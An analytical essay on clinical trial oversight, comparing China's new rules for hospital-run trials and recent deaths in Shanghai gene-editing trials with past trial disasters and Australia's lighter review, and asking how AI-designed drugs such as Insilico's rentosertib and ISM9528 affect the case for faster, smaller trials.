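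In early 2019, China's health ministry proposed that hospitals should need government approval before studying new biomedical technologies in people. The proposal stalled for years. *Key Takeaways on China’s Regulations on the Clinical Study and Clinical Translation* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final version, the State Council's Order No. 818, issued in 2025, replaced the proposed approval requirement with a filing requirement. The order therefore offers less protection than the 2019 draft proposed, but more than hospitals had been providing in practice.

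The order covers techniques that act on human cells or molecules and have not yet been used in ordinary Chinese medical care. The health ministry's list includes cell therapies, transplants of animal organs and brain-computer interfaces. Only top-grade hospitals may run the studies. The ministry must publish each study on file and name the hospital and the organisation that started it. After a severe adverse reaction, the hospital must report to the ministry within five working days and suspend the study until its ethics committee decides whether it can continue. The order does not require anyone to tell the public that a participant has died.

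The fines below are in yuan (about seven to the dollar). In the first two rows, fines are multiples of the illegal gains once those gains reach a million yuan.

| Offence | Penalty for the hospital | Penalty for those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a banned technology | 1–10 million, or 10–20 times the gains; five-year ban on such research | 100,000–200,000; banned for ten years to life |
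| Starting without adequate laboratory and animal evidence, or without committee approval | 500,000–5 million, or 5–10 times the gains; three-year ban | 20,000–100,000; five-year ban |
| No written consent, or false or hidden records | 100,000–500,000; study stopped | 10,000–30,000; two-year ban |
| Still failing to report a severe reaction after an order to do so | 20,000–50,000 | None specified |

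The penalty for silence is the weakest, a fine of $3,000 to $7,000. That is tiny compared with what a promising gene therapy could earn, although a hospital that hides the underlying records risks the heavier penalty in the third row.

Hospitals may not charge participants during a study, but they may charge patients once the ministry has approved the technology for ordinary use. This gives companies a way to earn money besides drug approval, which typically takes five to eight years (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) describes the draft rules on these approvals as an attempt to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment. For a technology to be approved, several hospitals must independently have found it safe and effective. It must also be either highly personalised or for a rare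 disease, and no similar drug may be on the Chinese market or in its final trials.

That last condition may itself lead developers to race for approval. Gu and colleagues warn that once one technology has won approval, the ministry may remove similar ones from its list, which would prevent their developers from using this route. A hospital that spends six months repeating an animal study could therefore lose access to the route because a rival won approval first.

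### What has happened since May 2026

Before the order took effect, BioCentury's *New rules add rigor while fueling China’s gene and cell therapy engine* (2026) predicted in January that it would preserve the hospital route's quick timelines, which attract developers, and Sami (2026), in *China’s new IIT rules expected to wipe out ‘gray market’*, reported in May that it would tighten oversight but make the route legitimate.

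In the first months, though, people in the industry told Caixin that the requirements had brought most advanced investigator-initiated trials to a halt. Thousands of projects were waiting, and none of the 93 studies registered by late summer involved gene editing. The rules allow a study to begin before it is filed, but hospitals evidently prefer to wait. Three earlier deaths became public only after the order was in force, and the publicity has probably made hospitals more cautious. In November Shanghai punished the researchers behind one of the trials involved and began special inspections of its hospitals, The Straits Times reports.

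This is good evidence that stricter rules can stop trials, at least for a while, but not yet that they drive trials to other countries. No one has shown that the missing gene-editing studies have moved to Australia or Honduras, and some may return once hospitals have learned the procedure. Studies that lacked adequate animal evidence should not return, since the order is meant to stop them.

### Do governments lower protection to win trials back?

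Most of the changes governments have made to attract trials shorten the wait for approval. India set deadlines, Europe merged its applications, and China hired reviewers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed even shorter deadlines. None of these changes requires a regulator to accept a riskier trial, but a deadline can lead an agency to accept one if it lacks the staff to review applications in time.

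A few changes did remove checks. India dropped its limit on how many trials one doctor may run. The limit had presumably given doctors more time for each participant. Since late 2023, Japan has generally stopped asking for a separate phase 1 trial in Japanese volunteers before the country joins an international study. Those phase 1 trials could reveal differences in how Japanese patients tolerate a dose, but the requests for them also kept Japanese patients out of many international studies and delayed their access to the resulting drugs.

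The United States now comes closest to the second claim, since its health department openly cites foreign competition as a reason to ask for less evidence before phase 1. Marty Makary, a former FDA commissioner, said China starts four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States and called this a competitive threat, but IQVIA's figures of 31% and 27% imply a much smaller gap. According to Caixin, the FDA's budget report for 2027 proposed a notification route modelled partly on China's investigator-initiated trials. By then, China was tightening its rules for those trials, with visible harm to its own industry.

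### What else attracts sponsors

Lighter protection explains little of China's rise. Chinese companies mostly test at home, as American ones do, and the drugs they test there have a much larger market since the insurance reform. Foreign sponsors have other reasons to come. Jain quotes a medical writer who puts direct costs at leading Chinese hospitals 30% lower and recruitment two to three times faster, partly because many patients there have not yet had any treatment for their disease. Such patients are useful to sponsors because earlier drugs can't distort the results. This attraction would remain even if China adopted every American rule. The exception is early cell and gene therapy, where the hospital route let developers avoid the drug regulator altogether. The halt since May suggests that lighter review mattered a great deal there.

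Lighter requirements explain much more of the movement to Australia than the tax incentive does. The notification route dates from 1991 and the current incentive from 2011, so the incentive can't account for sponsors who came earlier, though it may well have encouraged the later growth. IFP's figures imply that a small company spends $15 million during the months it would save by running its trial in Australia. Even if it could avoid only a fifth of that spending, it would save $3 million, over three times the rebate on a $2 million trial.

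Good organisation accounts for some of the time saved. For example, Clinical Leader reports that ethics committees approve trials in 21 to 28 days. But according to IFP, the largest saving comes from manufacturing work that Australian reviewers don't require. So the biggest reason small American companies go to Australia is probably that its reviewers ask for less evidence. The United States could probably win many of these companies back by requiring less evidence itself.

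## Whether participants are less safe under lighter review

Asking for less evidence makes sense only if volunteers don't come to more harm as a result. Australia ought to be the best place to check, because its ethics committees have approved first-in-human trials without a regulator's review since 1991. IFP states that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety. But it cites no study comparing Australia with the United States, and it doesn't give the number of volunteers or how many were harmed. Its statement could mean that someone compared the two countries and found no difference, or that nobody compared them.

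The 18,000 can't all be early trials either. Australia receives roughly a thousand new notifications a year, so 18,000 in about 20 years is close to its total for every phase. Many of those must be later trials of drugs that hundreds of people had already taken and that regulators elsewhere had reviewed. Those later trials provide little evidence of what happens when an ethics committee alone checks the toxicology of a drug nobody has taken before.

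Even a comparison of phase 1 trials alone could mislead. Some of the riskiest treatments go through Australia's other scheme, in which the regulator does review the safety data. Companies also choose which drugs to take to Australia. A country that tests mostly pills in healthy students will have fewer deaths than one that tests mostly cell therapies in people with advanced cancer, however good or bad its review is.

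Australia's record probably still rules out a very large difference in safety, though not a small one. Sponsors there must tell the regulator within seven days about an unexpected reaction that kills a participant or threatens their life. If lighter review seriously injured one volunteer in 100, there would by now be hundreds of cases, and someone would very likely have noticed.

### Why a small difference is hard to detect

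Suppose n people take a new drug and none of them dies. If each person's true risk of death is p, the chance that all of them survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that the true risk is no higher than 3/n. In a trial of 30 people the limit is about 10%, so a drug that would kill one person in 15 could still cause no deaths in the trial.

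Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues pooled 394 of Pfizer's phase 1 trials and reported in 2015 that none of the 11,028 healthy volunteers who took a drug had died. The risk of death in trials like those is therefore unlikely to be above one in 3,700. That is reassuring, but the trials all took place in one large company's own research units and excluded cancer drugs.

Comparing two systems takes many more people. Say one volunteer in 1,000 dies under full review and two in 1,000 die under lighter review. With 1,000 people in each group, we could easily see one death in each, or more deaths under full review than under lighter review. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual level of statistical significance, we would need about 23,500 people in each group, or nearly 800 30-person trials under each system. If both risks were a tenth as large, we would need ten times as many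 people.

Non-fatal injuries are more useful for this purpose because they happen more often. If the rate of serious side effects rose from 10 to 20 per 1,000, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to show it. Sponsors already report many of these events to the regulators in both countries. The regulators could settle much of the argument for very little money by publishing the events with the number of people treated, separately for healthy volunteers and patients.

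Nobody can calculate a death rate for China's investigator-initiated trials. McCarthy, in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, cites an analysis by Chinese researchers that counted more than 30,000 participants in such trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, twice as many as in trials the national regulator oversaw. Three deaths became public in the summer of 2026. Three deaths among 30,000 participants would be implausibly few for treatments that doctors often give to people with advanced cancer, so there have almost certainly been others. Hospitals had to report deaths to their ethics committees and the authorities but not to the public, according to Caixin. The three known deaths still show how local review can fail.

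### The girl in Shanghai

In July 2023 a couple asked the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu to develop a gene therapy for their young daughter. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that delays speech and learning. People with the syndrome usually have a normal life expectancy, and her case was mild, according to Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds*. Her father feared she would never live independently.

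Qiu's team designed a base editor, a tool that changes a single letter of DNA. Viruses would carry it to her brain from the spinal fluid. The editor was too big for one virus, so the team split its instructions between two (Palmgren, 2026, *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*). Getting enough of both into the brain would take hundreds of trillions of viruses.

Only the hospital reviewed the trial, according to the findings of an official Shanghai inquiry, which the state broadcaster published in full in 央视新闻's (CCTV News) *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). The hospital's ethics committee saw that the toxicology and safety evidence was insufficient and asked for more. The team didn't supply it, but the committee still approved the trial on 2 January 2025. The monkey study was finished in February. Four monkeys had moderate to severe liver damage, and one of them also had kidney damage.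 Qiu's team did not promptly pass the report to the doctor in charge of the clinical trial.

The family signed the consent form on 20 February, and the girl received the injection on 24 March. Within days she had a fever, had stopped passing urine and was losing platelets. She died on 31 March, aged six.

Accounts of what the parents knew differ. The parents say that the scientists who told them about the animal results seemed unconcerned, and that nobody mentioned death. In recordings the family made, Qiu assured them that there would be "no safety catastrophes". The inquiry found that the form warned of severe complications but did not give prominence to the risk of death. The bioethicist Hank Greely says in Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026) that this risk should always be mentioned in a first-in-human trial. Borrell reports in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*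 that the hospital also wrote a version of the form for the girl, telling her that her illness could get more serious over time.

The parents put the equivalent of about $860,000 into the project. Most of it went to the company that made the viruses and the company that tested them on monkeys. They also gave members of the team cash and presents worth about 1.06 million yuan (roughly $150,000). A hospital researcher, the first author on the team's scientific paper, took 900,000 yuan of this. The family badly wanted the project to continue, and it was giving money to the people who should have been looking for reasons to stop.

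Reporting inside the hospital worked, but nobody told the public. Two days after the death, the ethics committee met, blamed a clotting disorder that gene therapy can cause, and ended the study. In September 2025 the district health department fined the hospital about $3,600. In February 2026 *Nature* published the team's animal research without mentioning the girl, and the journal says nobody had told it about a human trial. Other parents of children with similar disorders then began asking about the therapy. The girl's parents complained to the university, which took no action, and their story came out on 23 July. *Nature* added a warning to the paper six days later, according to Retraction Watch.

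The inquiry reported on 13 November. Qiu and the paper's first author lost their jobs and were barred from government research projects for five years. The doctor in charge of the trial lost the post of head of the hospital's research department. The chair of the ethics committee, who had been a vice-president of the hospital, received a serious warning from the Communist Party. The investigators found no invented data, though the paper described some of the methods inaccurately.

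This case is the best evidence against leaving review to the hospital that wants to run the trial. The committee knew what was missing, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain its decision. To stop the trial, the committee, chaired by the hospital's vice-president, would have had to refuse a senior colleague. An outside regulator would have had much less reason to let the trial go ahead without the monkey report.

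The bioethicist Renzong Qiu (2026), in *The M Case*, calls the committee a rubber stamp and would prohibit trials of any new therapy that carries a risk of death or severe, irreversible harm. This is too broad, because it would have stopped the treatment of baby KJ, who was likely to die without it and received his first dose a month before the girl received hers. It is much easier to defend the narrower rule that a child with a mild, non-fatal condition should not be the first person to receive a treatment that might kill her.

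### The boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys the muscles and is eventually fatal, so there was a stronger case for taking a risk in a trial by the Shanghai company HuidaGene. The company used the same hospital route and enrolled only boys between four and eight. In 2025 its chief executive presented results from the first two patients at a large conference in New Orleans, when similar American efforts had run into trouble (*Second death in Chinese clinical trial rekindles debate on safety*, 2026). That August the fourth patient died of a severe immune reaction that made his lungs fail.

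HuidaGene had plenty of warning. The boy received a high dose of a treatment that used adeno-associated viruses, a common carrier for gene therapy. Four children had already died in an Astellas trial of another gene therapy that used this kind of virus, the fourth after liver complications (Staines, 2021, *Fourth child dies on Astellas’ gene therapy trial*). Astellas had lowered the dose after the first three deaths.

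An even closer precedent is the death in 2022 of Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old American who was the only patient in the first trial of CRISPR gene editing for Duchenne. His heart and then his lungs began to fail on the sixth day after the infusion, and he died two days later. Researchers concluded that his immune system had reacted to the virus and that the gene editor had not caused his death, according to Institut de Myologie's *Identification of the causes of death of the only patient treated*.

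The FDA had cleared both the Astellas trial and Horgan's, so a national regulator's review doesn't make high doses of these viruses safe. The difference is in what the public learned afterwards and how soon. Fortune (2022) carried a news agency's report of Horgan's death within about a month, before outsiders knew whether he had received the treatment, and the researchers later published the cause. HuidaGene said nothing publicly about the boy for a year, then issued a statement on 5 August 2026, after a long investigation by the news site STAT.

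The company says the death went through the hospital's ethics and oversight procedures on time, and that it submitted an analysis to a journal in January (The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial*, 2026). That may well be true, since the rules did not require a public announcement. A public database still lists the trial as completed with no results posted (SCGE's *Gene Therapy Trial Report*). HuidaGene has not said what the boy's parents knew about the earlier deaths, and the Shanghai inquiry's findings cover only the girl.

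At least one expert foresaw the deaths in the two gene-editing trials. Kiran Musunuru, who helped develop baby KJ's therapy, knew about the trials early on and told Cross (2026), in *Three deaths in China shake trust*, that they had "all the makings of a disaster". A regulator could have asked someone like him for advice before the first dose. A hospital committee could have too, but nothing required it to.

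### The man in RiboX's trial

The third patient was a man in his fifties with systemic sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system scars the skin and internal organs. He received an experimental treatment from the company RiboX that turns a patient's own immune cells into CAR-T cells, which destroy the cells that cause the disease. Ordinary CAR-T therapy modifies the immune cells in a laboratory, but RiboX injects genetic instructions that modify them inside the body. Another company had earlier tried an in-body treatment in five patients with blood cancer, and all five had severe side effects.

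The man died in March 2026. Much less is public about his case than about the girl's. PharmaVoice reports that he had significant existing medical conditions, but not what he was told about the risks or whether anyone investigated. In an interview for O'Connell's *This Company Wants To Lower CAR-T Risk With Subcutaneous Delivery*, RiboX's chief executive, Weiyi Zhang, argued that patients with severe forms of the disease have a prognosis no better than that of cancer patients. If the man was one of them, the risk may have been reasonable.

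Early in August the FDA allowed RiboX to test the treatment in the United States (RiboX Therapeutics, 2026). The death became public the same month. RiboX says it had told the FDA about the death in its application. The system should work this way, with the agency learning of a foreign death before any American takes the drug. The American trial will inject the treatment under the skin, and Zhang says the Chinese trial influenced its doses, safety precautions and rules on who may take part. But a patient in another company's trial could not have learned about the death, because what a company tells the FDA in an application is normally confidential.

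The RiboX death happened under light review, but that alone doesn't show that light review caused it, because similar treatments have also killed people in trials by larger companies. *CAR T-cell deaths in subjects with autoimmunity* (Giovannoni, 2026) reports that three participants in Novartis trials of CAR-T therapy for autoimmune diseases died when their immune systems became overactive. Bristol Myers Squibb disclosed in October that a patient with multiple sclerosis had died of pneumonia and sepsis (McKenzie, 2026, *BMS reveals death from septic pneumonia of multiple sclerosis patient*). Later that month, Artiva gave up its work on autoimmune diseases after patients died (Wu, 2026, *Artiva to quit autoimmune cell therapy work, cut staff after patient deaths*).

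### Three disasters under fuller review

The FDA, a federal advisory committee on gene therapy and the university's ethics board had all approved the trial that Jesse Gelsinger joined in 1999. He had a mild form of a liver disease that kills many newborn boys, and he controlled it with diet and medicine. The researchers had chosen stable adults on ethical advice, because the parents of a dying baby might agree to anything. The people taking the risk therefore had the least to gain, which was also the problem in Shanghai.

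Gelsinger received the highest dose in the trial. His immune system reacted within hours, and he died four days later, as Haseltine recounts in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*. The researchers had not met the conditions of their approvals. His ammonia level was above the limit in the protocol, and earlier participants had suffered liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and told the FDA. When the National Institutes of Health asked other researchers who used the same type of virus for their records, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time. From 2000, sponsors of gene therapy trials had to send the FDA a plan for monitoring their trials.

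The second disaster, at Northwick Park Hospital in London in March 2006, was a failure of science. The German company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. Britain's drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. Six healthy men received the drug about ten minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within two hours all six were seriously ill, and their organs began to fail. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

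The regulator found no fault in how the company had made the drug or how the doctors had given it. Tests in monkeys had failed to predict the reaction because, as scientists later showed, the immune cells responsible carry the drug's target in humans but not in those monkeys. A government panel concluded that for drugs like this, doctors should start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, rather than from the largest dose that is safe in animals. The dose in London was probably enough to occupy about 90% of the target. The panel also wanted doctors to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next, and regulators to seek outside experts' opinions on high-risk drugs. European guidelines adopted much of this in 2007.

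The main problem with the January 2016 drug trial in Rennes was how it was run. The French regulator and an ethics committee had approved the study of BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that was meant to treat pain and other conditions. Eighty-four people had taken it without serious harm, most of them at lower doses. Then six men began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went to hospital. The next morning, the staff gave the other five their sixth dose without first finding out what was wrong with him. He died a week after falling ill, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

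French inspectors criticised the research centre for continuing the trial, for not telling the other five participants why they might want to leave it, and for taking several days to inform the regulator. Scientific advisers also questioned the 50-milligram dose, because the drug already blocked its target almost completely at a small fraction of that amount. In 2017 European regulators changed their guidelines to ask sponsors to justify the maximum dose, set stopping rules in advance, and review each group's results before treating the next group.

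### What central review catches

We can look at the trials reviewers stop to see what they catch, since disasters show only what they missed. In fiscal 2013, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 first-time investigational new drug applications (INDs) and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on clinical hold, according to figures cited by the National Center for Health Research. More than half of the 125 became active within a year.

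Reviewers found a serious enough problem in about one file in 11, a good result for a review that takes a month, and sponsors could usually fix it. The 125 holds include trials that would have harmed someone, but also trials whose sponsors had left out a test result that would have turned out fine. Most of the holds concerned manufacturing, where both are easy to imagine. Nobody knows how many holds prevented a serious injury. If one in 25 did, the review made five trials safer that year; if one in four did, it made about 30 safer. The figures leave out most gene and cell therapies, which a different FDA centre reviews.

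The FDA has the files it would need to help answer this question, because many companies that start trials in Australia later send it an IND for the same drug. If the agency often objected to an impurity in a batch that volunteers there had already taken, we would know that Australian ethics committees were missing something. If it rarely objected, or if the defects it found had not harmed the volunteers, the case for the Australian system would be much stronger.

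### Which safeguards seem to matter

| Case | Who approved the trial | What people missed or ignored | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 1999 | FDA, federal advisory committee, ethics board | Liver damage in earlier participants | One death |
| TGN1412, 2006 | British regulator, ethics committee | The drug acted differently on human immune cells | Six people critically ill |
| BIA 10-2474, 2016 | French regulator, ethics committee | The first volunteer's illness | One death, four others injured |
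| Girl in Shanghai, 2025 | The hospital | Liver and kidney damage in monkeys | One death |
| HuidaGene, 2025 | The hospital | Earlier deaths after high doses of similar viruses | One death |
| RiboX, 2026 | The hospital | Not public | One death |

The number of approvals doesn't seem to matter much by itself. Gelsinger's trial had three, and the London and Rennes trials had two each. But the table includes only failures, not the dangerous trials that reviewers stopped, so it doesn't show that approvals are useless. A second approval adds little when both reviewers read the same file and ask the same questions. In London, both bodies relied on the same monkey studies.

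Expertise matters more, at least for unusual treatments. The right immunologist might have asked what TGN1412 would do to human cells at the planned dose. It matters little whether that immunologist works for a ministry or advises a hospital committee, as long as someone has to consult them. An ordinary pill in a well-known class doesn't need this expertise, so a review system can let most trials through quickly and reserve its experts for the few likely to go badly wrong.

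In Philadelphia, Rennes and Shanghai, somebody had a warning before the next dose and carried on, so expertise alone would not have been enough. The people who could have stopped were running the trial or worked for the institution that was. An independent monitor who sees results as they arrive and can halt the dosing would address this problem. Advocates of faster review would give up little by accepting one, because most of the monitor's work takes place after the first dose and needn't delay the start of the trial. Treating people one at a time limits the harm when the monitor is too late. TGN1412 would probably have injured one man instead of six if the doctors had waited a day after dosing the first.

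Compulsory reporting mostly protects people in other trials, and that protection is limited. HuidaGene gave a child a high dose even though Horgan's death was public knowledge. But reporting only to an ethics committee or a regulator leaves patients unable to protect themselves. After the *Nature* paper appeared, parents were asking about Qiu's therapy without knowing that it had killed the only child who received it, and even Order No. 818 would not require anyone to tell them.

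## What AI-designed drugs change

The reviewers in those cases each had one unusual drug to consider. AI could soon give reviewers many more, because it speeds up the search for new drugs much more than it speeds up trials.

An AI-designed drug is one for which AI did most of the work of finding the molecule, and sometimes also its biological target, the part of the body's chemistry the drug acts on. At Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, one program searches biological data and scientific papers for a target, and another proposes molecules to act on it. Chemists then make and test the most promising ones. Foster reports in *Can AI uncover a new path to non-opioid pain relief?* that the company takes 12 to 18 months on average to nominate a candidate, the molecule it will prepare for human trials.

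Using AI to design a drug does not make the body respond to it any faster. Liver damage may take weeks to appear, and a lung disease may take a year to get measurably worse. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with four years of laboratory work and eight of trials and review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total is still 8.4 years, and trials and review take up 95% of it.

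Companies therefore have more to gain from changes to the rules on trials. Insilico nominated 11 candidates in the first ten months of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026). At the prices IFP gives, phase 1 trials of all 11 would cost between $13 million and $73 million, and nobody can say beforehand which are worth the money. A company in that position wants to test each candidate in a few people quickly and cheaply, and then run smaller or shorter final trials of the candidates that remain.

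AI companies also need results from early human trials to improve their models. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, points out that today's models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, which imperfectly predict what happens in people. A country where early trials start quickly can therefore offer an AI company better training data as well as earlier results for a single drug.

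### Safe drugs that may not work

An analysis for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Sixty had got through phase 1 and eight through phase 2. Some of the other 52 may still have been in phase 2 or waiting to start it, so they can't all be counted as failures. "AI-enabled" is a broad term that can cover a drug that chemists designed and software only matched to a disease.

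*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues, is a better guide to success because it counts only completed trials. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules, 21 succeeded in phase 1, a much higher share than the usual 40% to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average.

This pattern makes sense because software can learn from thousands of known molecules which ones reach the bloodstream and which harm the liver, but it has far less data on whether blocking a new target will cure a disease. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, for example, was safe in a phase 2 trial in 2023 but did not reduce itching or inflammation. If the pattern holds, volunteers in phase 1 trials of AI-designed drugs will be somewhat safer than usual, while patients in phase 2 trials will be no more likely than usual to benefit. But the samples of 24 and ten are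 small, and companies have some freedom in which drugs they call AI-discovered.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico's most advanced drug, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI found both the molecule and its target, an enzyme called TNIK. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* reports that Insilico nominated the drug as a candidate in February 2021, 18 months after its software first identified the target. The company tested it in animals with scarred lungs, kidneys and skin, and later that year gave a tiny dose to a few volunteers in Australia.

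For the phase 2a trial, doctors at more than 20 hospitals in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of rentosertib for 12 weeks. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects of any kind were about as common with the placebo (71% of patients) as with the drug (72% to 83%), though liver problems and diarrhoea made some patients stop taking rentosertib.

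The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. GEN's *Insilico plans pivotal trial for AI-based IPF candidate* gives the company's preliminary results, an average gain of 98.4 ml at the highest daily dose and a loss of 62.3 ml with the placebo. In the final results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the gain was the same but the placebo group's loss had shrunk to 20.3 ml, which cut the apparent benefit from about 161 ml to 119 ml. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients. Given the paper's margins of error, the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 ml.

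These results justify a larger trial, but they don't yet show that rentosertib works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3, and described the trial as the world's first for a drug from generative AI. The qualifier "generative" is necessary because Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which other kinds of software helped to design, had already succeeded in phase 3 in 2025. Foster reports that the rentosertib trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

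AI helped Insilico get from a first idea to a drug candidate in 18 months, but the company then took more than five and a half years to reach phase 3. That trial is in China, so the FDA could question whether its results apply to American patients, as it did with sintilimab. Patients outside China may have to wait for another trial.

### One volunteer in Abu Dhabi

In July 2026, Insilico nominated its painkiller ISM9528 as a possible replacement for opioids. The company calls the drug's target "Target Z" and has not identified it. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi lab advances AI search for non-opioid painkillers* (2026) reported that month that Insilico expected human trials by 2027 and might run them in Australia.

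Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and chief executive, took the first dose in late October at a clinic in Abu Dhabi. He was the only volunteer, and the trial's registration lists a planned enrolment of one. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health and the Emirates Drug Establishment, the national drug regulator, had approved the study, according to Nexithon Technologies. Zhavoronkov took doses of 25, 45 and then 90 milligrams, three days apart. To test how the drug affected pain, staff passed electric current through his ankle, put his hands in ice water and painted his torso with capsaicin, which makes chillies burn.

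In a stock exchange notice of 17 November, *英矽智能完成AI驱动的非鸦片类止痛候选药物ISM9528探索性试验首例人体给药* (2026), Insilico Medicine announced the first human dose of ISM9528 in an exploratory study of healthy adults. Zhavoronkov signed the notice as chairman and chief executive without mentioning that he had taken the drug himself. The company disclosed that he had on 3 December in *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026).

The animal evidence is promising but limited. In one experiment, ISM9528 made animals with an injured spinal nerve less sensitive to touch, and higher doses had a greater effect. In another, researchers injected animals with acetic acid and counted how often they writhed over 30 minutes. Morphine cut the writhing by about half, and ISM9528 cut it further. Carol Satler, who leads some of Insilico's clinical work, declined to give Foster a percentage because the experiments were short and used few animals.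 Satler also acknowledged that the results of such tests may not translate well to humans.

It is less clear what Insilico knew about the drug's toxicity. The November notice mentions broad safety screening in cells and animals with good results, but gives no figures. Geekweek Interia's *AI stworzyła lek przeciwbólowy. Prezes przetestował go na sobie* (2026) reports that the company had completed a full set of preclinical tests. Foster, however, wrote some time after the July nomination that Insilico was still preparing the toxicology and manufacturing evidence for an IND. The company may have finished early, or the Emirati authorities may have accepted less than a full IND would require. Accepting less would not be unusual in itself, since the FDA also accepts a smaller set of animal studies for some exploratory trials that use only a few limited doses.

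Treating one person and waiting three days before each higher dose was cautious and followed the advice of the panel on the London disaster. But it produces almost no evidence about safety. If one volunteer comes to no harm, we can be 95% confident only that the risk of harm is below 95%. The trial did show that the drug enters the blood quickly and that half of it is gone after about nine hours. Insilico has published no results on pain relief. Any from this trial would mean little, because Zhavoronkov knew what he was taking, had no placebo for comparison and stands to profit if the drug succeeds.

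One person's reactions are also hard to interpret. Zhavoronkov has often tested his company's drugs on himself. Center for Genetics and Society's *Biotech execs in search of human guinea pigs find eager subjects* describes an earlier time he noticed some swelling. He later suspected that the drug had interacted with tomato juice. In a trial with 40 people and a placebo group, researchers could have checked whether others on the drug also had swelling.

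Zhavoronkov told Semafor that the drug is nearly as powerful as a morphine injection, without the side effects or the risk of addiction. Nexithon Technologies points out that this is a claim rather than a finding. It also cites Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who told *The Wall Street Journal* that such early tests can help a company drop a bad drug before spending heavily on it, but that they can't replace formal trials.

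Insilico emphasises that only four months passed between the nomination and the first dose, compared with IFP's typical 19 months in Australia and 26.5 in the United States. But most of the AI work was done by July, when the company had its molecule. The remaining steps took little time because the study needed only a few capsules, one volunteer and the consent of two authorities willing to act quickly. Semafor reports that Abu Dhabi is spending billions of dollars to attract biotechnology firms, so it has a motive to be quick. Nobody has published what evidence its regulators required, so we can't tell whether Insilico chose lighter rules or used the laboratory and clinic it had nearby.

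Insilico also tested another drug abroad, but probably not because of lighter rules. ISM8969 is a pill for inflammation in the brain. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared a US trial, but the first volunteer took the drug in Australia, in June. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的NLRP3抑制剂ISM8969 I期临床试验首例人体给药* (2026) describes a randomised, placebo-controlled trial in 80 healthy volunteers and 20 obese adults at risk of heart disease. The company had already gathered the evidence the FDA wanted, so it had little to gain from Australia's lower requirements. It more likely chose Australia for lower costs, the tax rebate or quicker hospital contracts. A trial with 100 participants will also provide far more evidence about safety than one chief executive can.

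### Could better drugs justify shorter trials?

In an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that trials would become much faster as AI got better at designing drugs: "let's say, they will take one year".

This idea has some mathematical support. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. And if most drugs that reach the final trial are effective, a regulator can trust a weaker trial. Suppose 1,000 drugs each face one decisive trial, which passes 80% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. The last column of the table shows a smaller trial that needs just over a third as many patients but passes 20% of the drugs that don't work.

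| | One drug in ten works | Half of them work | Half work, smaller trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| Useless drugs that pass | About 23 | About 13 | 100 |
| Useless share of the drugs that pass | 22% | 3% | 20% |

If AI improved drug candidates enough that half of them worked, smaller trials would give patients five times as many good drugs as before, with about the same proportion of useless ones. But phase 2 results so far show no sign that AI has raised the success rate that much. If a regulator accepted smaller trials too early, when only one in ten candidates worked, it would approve 180 useless drugs and only 80 that work.

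Smaller trials also reveal less about side effects, no matter how confident people are that the drug works. Even if all 320 patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug, a harm that affects fewer than one person in 100 could easily go unnoticed.

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Even for an excellent drug, the sponsor has to recruit patients at many hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to progress. Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. The disease has an unusually reliable rat model, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But fractures are rare, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

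High costs are probably not the whole explanation, because a new osteoporosis drug would also have to compete with cheap, effective ones that already exist. But the example shows that trials can stay long even when most of the drugs work. Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises investment in a treatment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves every drug but leaves trials as they are, companies will favour diseases where trials give results quickly, and treatment for slower diseases will fall further behind.

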